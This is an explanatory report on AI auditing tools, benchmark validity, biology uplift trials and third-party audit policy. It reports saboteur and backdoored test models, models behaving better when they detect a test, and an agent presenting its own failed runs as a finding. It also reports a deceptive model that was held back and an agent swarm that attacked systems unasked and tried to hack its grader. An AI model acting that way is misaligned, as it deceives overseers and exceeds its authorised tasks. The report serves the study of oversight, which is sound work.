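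He got all five right. Petri's own summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, which the judge had usually flagged correctly. That evidence disappeared when the system averaged over thousands of conversations. Someone guessing would sort five models correctly about one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew that three were saboteurs. This is encouraging evidence that a person working with Petri can identify saboteurs, but the test was very small.

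The test was harder than a normal audit in one way, because the two innocent models also behaved erratically. Treutlein and colleagues say that Petri would have caught all three saboteurs on its own if they had been compared with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. The test was easier in another way, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) compared human auditors with and without AI help. They had 71 people look for failures in AI shopping assistants. The auditors' average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% when they had agents to suggest attacks, flag failures and draft reports. The auditors also tended to accept the agents' verdicts and drafts with little change, so an agent's mistake could easily reach the final report. Park and colleagues showed the results to four practitioners, who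 wanted evaluations of the auditing agents themselves.

### Planted faults as a reference standard

Nobody has a full list of a commercial model's faults, so an auditor who finds none may be right or may have missed some. If researchers plant a fault in a model, they know of at least one that the auditor should find. Planting faults is probably the best reference standard available for auditing agents, but it has several weaknesses.

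Training may fail to plant the intended fault in a model. Before running their own experiments in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 models from a smaller AuditBench set, built on Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, against criteria fixed in advance. Only seven clearly showed the planted behaviour. If a model hardly ever shows the behaviour it was trained to have, an agent that misses it has made no real mistake. The main AuditBench results come from a larger base model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of those models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained model, which is reassuring but doesn't mean that all of them showed it often.

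AuditBench didn't remove the odd habits that Llama already had, and an agent that reported a real problem that hadn't been planted got no credit for it.

AuditBench also measures sensitivity but barely measures specificity. Every target had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so an agent that reported ten different faults in every model might score quite well. A company deciding whether to delay a release would want to know how often an auditor raises a false alarm. Measuring that requires clean models, like the two that Treutlein and colleagues included.

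It is also unclear how closely planted faults resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant them leaves traces that may make their target models easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour arose more diffusely. If so, all the success rates in AuditBench are too optimistic. The effect on the ranking of tools is harder to predict, because some tools probably rely on those traces more than others.

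### Later comparisons

Some later evidence supports the view that the default instructions held Petri back. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference in a small model, for owls in one version and for the soft drink Fanta in another. They wrote instructions telling Petri to look for hidden preferences, then ran Petri and the AuditBench investigator 30 times on each version. Petri found the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%, compared with 13% and 17% for the investigator.

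The researchers also altered the models in several ways to try to reveal the preference, and Petri did better than its rival on every version. But the test covered only two preferences, and Petri's tailored instructions may have given it a hint that its rival lacked. The result is evidence that Petri does much better when someone tells it roughly what to look for. Auditors can do that only if they already suspect a particular problem.

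*ANCHOR* (2026) reports that target models refused harmful tasks far less often with its own auditor than with Petri, even when Petri had the same tasks and a stronger model. The researchers had trained their auditor for this purpose, and they scored each system by how much harmful behaviour it provoked. Petri's users often want to know how a model behaves under less pressure. A comparison by people with no stake in either system would be more convincing.

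Petri's results also depend on details of the set-up that a user might think unimportant. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave the auditor extra background material and measured how strongly coding agents seemed to cheat on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, one auditor-target pair's average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this effect remained when the auditor saw only the abstract of the benchmark's paper. Giving the auditor an unrelated piece of software as inspiration cut another pair's score from 4.8 to 1.3.

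Each of these averages comes from about 20 conversations, and neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours the researchers tested. But a change of four points is probably larger than most differences between models. Two models' Petri scores are comparable only if the auditor, its instructions and its background material were the same for both.

AuditBench tested the first version of Petri. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. It also made the original scenarios more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. With the filter and the rewritten scenarios together, Claude models typically showed 47% fewer signs of having noticed the test. But the more realistic scenarios also placed opportunities to misbehave later and among more mundane material,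 and some targets missed them. A low score from the new version can therefore mean either that the target noticed an opportunity and didn't take it, or that it didn't notice one.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that users will see its results as independent of any AI company. Petri's third version can be combined with a tool for studying one chosen behaviour in depth, which might suit AuditBench's targets better than the original sabotage scenarios did. *Petri Dish*, also from Meridian Labs, describes an add-on that runs the target inside the real software that coding agents use, with its real instructions and tools. Petri's users can now object that AuditBench is out of date, as surgeons can object to a trial of a nail that has since been redesigned. Running the newer versions on the same 56 models would be a good way to test that objection.

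## Benchmark scores and trials with people

A benchmark usually measures how capable a model is, but the people who rely on the score mostly use it as a stand-in for what will happen when someone uses the model. They want to know things such as whether a nurse will make fewer mistakes, or whether an amateur could make something dangerous.

Doctors rely on stand-ins too. They measure cholesterol because people with high cholesterol have more heart attacks, and waiting for the heart attacks would take years. The trials of compression stockings counted clots without symptoms for much the same reason. Manufacturers test implants in cadaver bones before surgeons use them in patients.

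A stand-in measure can mislead even when it usually tracks the outcome. People with infections often have fevers, but paracetamol brings down the fever without curing the infection. Similarly, a developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on questions very similar to the benchmark's, but the model may be no more useful.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) says that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were abilities. Kearns gives several reasons why they aren't: models may have seen the questions in training, the answer key may be wrong, and small changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can shift scores substantially.

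### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025) is the largest review so far of how researchers build these tests. Of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, a team of 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a reader can't easily tell whether a higher score is due to chance. On a benchmark of 500 questions, scores of 72% and 70% are less than one standard error apart if the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

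Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. The reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as a suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, which comes closer to checking whether the score is a good stand-in for real-world performance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

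Another weakness was that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition of what they were trying to measure. Of the papers, 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as tends to happen with ideas like "harmlessness". A contested definition is still better than none, because it tells readers what the researchers had in mind.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how a reasonable-looking set of questions can mislead. Some mathematics exams don't allow calculators, so examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those questions won't predict how well it works with larger numbers.

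The review covers papers up to 2024 whose titles or abstracts contained the word "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". It misses benchmarks that companies released without peer review, probably including some that developers rely on heavily. A language model did the first round of screening, and the reviewers had checked its decisions against people's on only 50 papers. Most papers had only one expert reader. Two experts read the same 46 papers, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.52, which is moderate. The percentages are therefore rough, and company benchmarks could be better or worse than those reviewed.

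Some more recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and reviews other people's benchmarks. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported its latest verdicts in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge another four. Eight benchmarks is a tiny sample, and they may not be typical, but the problems don't seem to have gone away.

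### Novices with AI on biology benchmarks

In biology, it matters a lot whether benchmark scores are a good guide to how much a model would help people. A leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test of practical virology questions, and companies and governments worry that such models could help amateurs make biological weapons. But an amateur would have to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and act on the right ones. Uplift trials can test whether people manage some of these steps.

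Two teams published uplift studies in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on questions and coding tasks from eight biology benchmarks, all done on a computer. Ten of the novices, who had backgrounds in subjects like English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did a single long task with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

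The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is really an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so for novices without AI, who were right about 5% of the time, the odds were:

0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053

Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or 18%. This is consistent with the paper's statement that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. AI therefore made the novices about three and a half times as accurate, not four times. On the same baseline, the interval for accuracy runs from about 12% to 27%.

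Novices with AI still did much better on the virology test, scoring 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it. Experts working without AI scored 22.2%, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

The novices didn't get the most out of the models, though. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25% with AI, while the best model alone scored 49%. The main exception was *Humanity's Last Exam*, a general benchmark on which novices with AI beat the best model by 28% to 21%. But a few participants had found questions from this benchmark online, which may have helped them.

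AI also made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, so there was less for AI to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The design has some weaknesses. The ten people without a science background produced the results for six of the eight benchmarks. They switched between conditions in a fixed pattern and chose tasks from a list that showed the condition, so allocation was predictable, as it was in the hip trials that used dates of birth. Most people who did the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. If working without AI was tedious, some may have tried less hard at those tasks, which would make AI look more useful than it was.

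### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI helps people do the physical work. It recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to have access to both AI and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

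The novices had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked on five tasks that modelled the skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no methods, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the whole sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. There was no sign that AI helped, but the trial was far too imprecise to show that it made no difference.

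The secondary results were more favourable to AI. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. Two-sided tests would roughly double them.

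After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right.

The trial also measured how far people got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These are not 22 independent pieces of evidence, because only people who completed one step could attempt the next. A further analysis of progress put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Modest help therefore seems more likely than none.

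Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were too high, and the predicted gap didn't appear.

### Why the results may differ

The two results look very different side by side. (The odds ratio for the laboratory trial is a rough calculation from its counts.)

| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
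|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Questions and coding tasks from eight benchmarks | Five hands-on tasks over eight weeks |
| Success without AI | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Success with AI | Over 17% | 5.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.78 (0.2 to 3.0) |

Low statistical power is part of the explanation. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting one of 3, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit.

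But low statistical power probably isn't the whole explanation. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing in the laboratory by 4.16, about 17 people in the AI group should have finished, but only four did. The two intervals barely overlap, and if the true effects were the same, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. That figure is rough because the laboratory trial had only nine successes, but it suggests that the two studies measured different effects.

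Benchmarks and trials with people differ most obviously in their tasks. A model can answer a benchmark question by itself, but a person has to do the laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

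Novices also have trouble using AI well, and a laboratory may make this worse. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to notice such mistakes or ask good follow-up questions. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used AI more didn't do better in cell culture, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed much.

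The participants differed too. Some of the people in the computer-based study had already tested language models or written prompts for them, while the laboratory volunteers had four hours of training. The choice of models probably matters less, because both studies offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others.

None of these explanations is easy to confirm, because the two studies differed in their people, tasks, incentives and scoring, any of which could account for the difference in results. Each study also compared AI with no AI, so neither tested whether a benchmark or a laboratory trial better predicts danger.

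A better design would randomise novices once and have the same people attempt both the benchmark questions and the laboratory work. To find out whether a benchmark can stand in for a laboratory trial, researchers would also need to repeat this with several models and check whether higher-scoring models helped people more in the laboratory. There has been only one laboratory trial of this size, so researchers cannot yet make that comparison.

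Even the laboratory trial was only a stand-in for the real work, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The trial could therefore have missed ways AI would help, as well as obstacles AI couldn't remove.

### A tie on an index and a gap by hand

Combining many benchmarks may help if single ones are unreliable. Kearns argues that many separate measurements should estimate an ability better than any one of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch's revision of the index, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

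In November 2026, two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied on this index. But Epoch's Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when people graded the models on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any of the tasks.

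Each percentage is the share of points on a checklist that a model's work met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round in October, in which graders judged each piece of work on the same points they would use for an employee's. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model had one attempt at each task and about as much background information as a new employee.

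Graders working this way can catch mistakes that an automatic score might miss. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

An index can miss such weaknesses if all its benchmarks miss them, and more precise statistics can't correct for that. Combining model judges into a panel has the same limit when all the judges share a gap. Epoch's researchers point out that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

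The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure), the 95% confidence interval for a 17-point gap over 11 tasks, the number in October, would run from about 0 to 34 points. The tasks also come from one organisation, and another employer might find a smaller gap or prefer the other model.

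The two methods agreed in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% by hand, and their index scores were close, at 166 and 169. The disagreement over the later pair is a good reason to check an index against real work, but two pairs of models are too few to show how often the index is misleading.

### Trials of models that companies have replaced

Developers could reasonably reply that they can run a benchmark on the day they finish a model, while hardly anyone may still use the models tested in a trial with people by the time its results come out. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-5, and its results came out six months later. By late 2026, companies had replaced all the main models in the trial with much stronger ones.

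Trials are also expensive. The laboratory volunteers attended an average of 37 sessions each and worked more than 22,000 hours in total, and the result was still imprecise. By the formula used earlier for hip implants, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than four times as many people as took part. A benchmark can have thousands of questions for a tiny fraction of the cost.

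A quick benchmark is often the sensible choice for tracking progress from month to month or deciding which models deserve closer study. But its low cost doesn't make it a better measure of what people can achieve with a model. If the score has little to do with that, adding questions will make it more precise without making it more relevant. Uncertainty estimates take almost no extra work to add to a benchmark, yet most of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues left them out.

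How long a trial stays useful depends partly on its result. A trial that found a large benefit from AI would still be a useful warning a year later, because newer models are unlikely to help people less unless developers have added safeguards. A trial that found little benefit goes out of date much faster. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

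Slower measures can also be repeated. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for a later model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. People have therefore judged several generations of models on the same kind of work in little more than a year. This is easier than running a trial, since nobody has to recruit and train novices, but it needs far more human judgement than an ordinary benchmark.

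Researchers could make trials quicker by measuring how far people get rather than whether they finish. In the laboratory trial, progress through the steps gave a clearer signal than the few completions. But progress is another proxy, since someone who gets further through a difficult procedure may still fail at the end.

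## Outside audits in law and company policy

Developers already use test results to decide which AI models to release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it didn't meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, along with the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

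Holding back a finished product is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is good evidence that it takes its tests seriously, but much weaker evidence that the tests are accurate. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and judged the result, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a different test would have cleared GPT-6.1 or stopped a model that OpenAI released. Several companies and legislatures now want outsiders to do some of this checking.

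### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

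Amodei was partly reacting to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. In the essay, he also concedes that Anthropic's own safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, seized on that line as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

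Anthropic committed to the proposal without waiting for other companies. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that METR's team of six has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

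### Proposals for everyone else

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Straits Times reports that the audits are to be independent and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu was more critical, summarising the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

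Amodei (2026) wants Congress to make such checks compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself, and slower development overall. The law might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

An earlier Anthropic proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have each leading developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one.

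Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November outline has been received coolly outside Anthropic. Federal legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

The Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which differs from the transparency laws in California and New York mainly by requiring independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A draft by members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would greatly expand that requirement. Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law should override the states' laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* discusses this dispute in its account of the draft Great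 American AI Act.

Two California legislators announced in June that they were amending their bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). The bills concern the standards that outside assessments should meet.

| Measure | Who would have to act | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six AI companies | Internal controls, independent audits, board oversight | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |
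| Anthropic's commitment | Anthropic | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Began in October 2026, voluntary |
| Amodei's outline | Leading AI developers | Risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on pace | Published in November 2026 as a suggestion for legislation |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Large AI developers | Much broader independent audits than in Illinois | Draft |
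| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | Independent third-party audits | Passed by the legislature |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Outside assessors and those who use them | Standards for independent assessments | Proposed, with joint amendments announced in June 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | A yearly bias audit of hiring tools, with a published summary | Enforced since July 2023 |

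A compulsory test doesn't necessarily give the tester much power. Comments published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examine a proposed federal framework in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test models before release. The agency couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The test would matter only if the agency had enough staff to meet its deadlines. The comments also question the plan to build a private auditing industry from scratch when there are only about five leading developers. A government body might assess them faster and more independently.

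### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Most of these measures are too new to have a track record, but New York City's Local Law 144 has one. It covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion, if the employer relies heavily on it. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the year before its use. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

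The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 72 of 300 women for interview (invented figures). The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.80. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

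Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might well be breaking others.

The ratio is also less precise than it looks. In the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 1.03, so the result is consistent with either a serious bias against women or no bias. Even a ratio of exactly 1 wouldn't show that the tool picks good candidates, or that managers treat men and women equally after the tool has made its selection.

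The data may not describe the employer's own applicants, because the city's rules let employers rely in some circumstances on records pooled from several users of the same tool. A tool might favour one group at a bank and another at a hospital, and the pooled ratio could still be close to 1.

### More reports, but fairer hiring?

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 required notices to candidates.

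The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may have decided that their software falls outside the legal definition because a person makes the final decision. Employers make that judgement themselves, usually without explaining it to anyone, so an outsider can't tell an employer that has no duty to publish from one that is ignoring its duty.

The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible city department relied largely on complaints, but had received only two about hiring tools in about two years. Candidates can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer has used. State auditors also made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, and operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

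The city department had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. These were mostly judgements about whether employers had published the right documents, which ought to be much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe.

The two reviews show that the law produced some published reports and that the city enforced it weakly. Neither measured who got hired, so it is unknown whether the law made hiring fairer. To find out, researchers would need hiring records from before and after the audits, ideally with records from similar employers elsewhere for comparison. They would also need to know which employers used the tools, and the law doesn't reliably make that information available.

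### No agreed criteria

Local Law 144 at least has a formula, so two auditors with the same data should calculate the same impact ratio, even if it is a poor measure of fairness. Auditors have no comparable formula for judging whether an AI company manages its risks adequately, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points to little agreement even on what the key risks are.

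In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look at whole AI systems, not only the models inside them. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and the proposals covered more than 28 different approaches. The search ended in November 2024, and only 29.3% of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, so the review may not reflect current practice at the leading companies.

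Davis and her co-authors contrast this with aerospace, where auditors are independent, follow a common standard, and test at the level where the fault could occur. If the danger comes from how two parts work together, they test the parts together. An AI auditor who tests only a model can miss a fault that appears once a company connects the model to its files and tools.

### Would two auditors reach the same finding?

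There is very little evidence on whether two teams auditing the same AI company would agree. The obvious way to find out is to give both teams the same access, keep them apart, and compare their findings before either publishes. Some disagreement would be harmless, since one team may spend longer on a subject. But if one team judged a safeguard adequate and the other inadequate, a company's result would depend on which team it hired.

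Government institutes have done something slightly similar. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The institutes mainly wanted to improve their testing methods and learn how to run comparable tests in different countries. That is useful groundwork, but it doesn't show how often independent auditors agree about a company.

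Anthropic and an outside reviewer, METR, for example, assessed the same risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The agreement is only modest evidence that the assessment was right, because METR had read Anthropic's report and relied partly on its data. The disagreement may be more useful. A threshold is meant to make a company act before the danger is serious, so two assessors can agree that the risk is low and still give the company different advice.

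METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A second team with equally good access could therefore reasonably reach a different conclusion.

### Mistakes that readers can't see

Auditors can also make technical mistakes that don't show in their published figures. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the mistakes they made while auditing five safety benchmarks with two AI models. They edited the benchmark questions and observed how the scores changed. Changing only the format of a question should make little difference, while reversing its meaning should usually change the right answer.

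For two of the benchmarks, one of the formatting changes never reached the model because the software had written it to a field that the scoring program didn't read. The scores hardly moved, so anyone looking at them might have concluded that the benchmarks were very stable. In another case, the software could extract an answer from only 44% of a model's responses and marked the rest wrong. The researchers introduced another fault while repairing an earlier one, and noticed it only when they inspected the raw output.

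They then applied six checks to the ten combinations of benchmark and model. None of the ten results qualified as confirmatory, which required passing every check. No result could have qualified, because two of the checks were still only proposals. Three results were ineligible, three relied on scoring methods that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check, and two were exploratory.

The zero therefore can't be used to estimate how often audits go wrong. The mistakes are better evidence, though they come from one team working with two small models. They show that an auditor can publish a precise and entirely wrong figure in good faith. A second team might catch such an error if it used its own software, but probably wouldn't if it reused the first team's code.

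### Who controls the auditor

Critics of Amodei's proposal doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

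Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, and Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports partly answers the criticism. A company that completely controlled its evaluator would probably not have made that promise. But the arrangement is voluntary, and METR has no legal power to make Anthropic fix any problems it finds.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by the industry and observes that the proposal comes from the company currently winning the AI race. In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November outline "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. Karpf wants companies to have less influence over their own oversight, which is a reason for keeping the auditors but changing who appoints them.

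Payment creates a similar problem. Companies pay for most third-party audits of their own algorithms, according to a study cited in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026). An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three points: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's technology shares parts with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade would be the lowest of the three.

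The point about shared technology matters most when AI agents do some of the auditing. Suppose that a system and its auditor each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same fault 4% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation ρ, the chance is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%, three times as many faults as with independent auditors. At that correlation, any number of auditors of the same kind is worth no more than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine model judges from seven families that was worth roughly two independent votes.

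### Access and evidence

Even an independent auditor may not be able to show readers why its conclusions are right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

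Readers therefore know how much is missing, which is an improvement on a company's own report. But they have to take METR's interpretation largely on trust. METR says much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and other researchers can't examine it to challenge that interpretation.

Inside access also doesn't guarantee that the auditor sees accurate records. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the company or AI system under audit usually produces the logs and may be able to change them. Technical safeguards can make tampering detectable, but an unaltered log can still omit something important, such as the second half of a long response if the system records only the first half.

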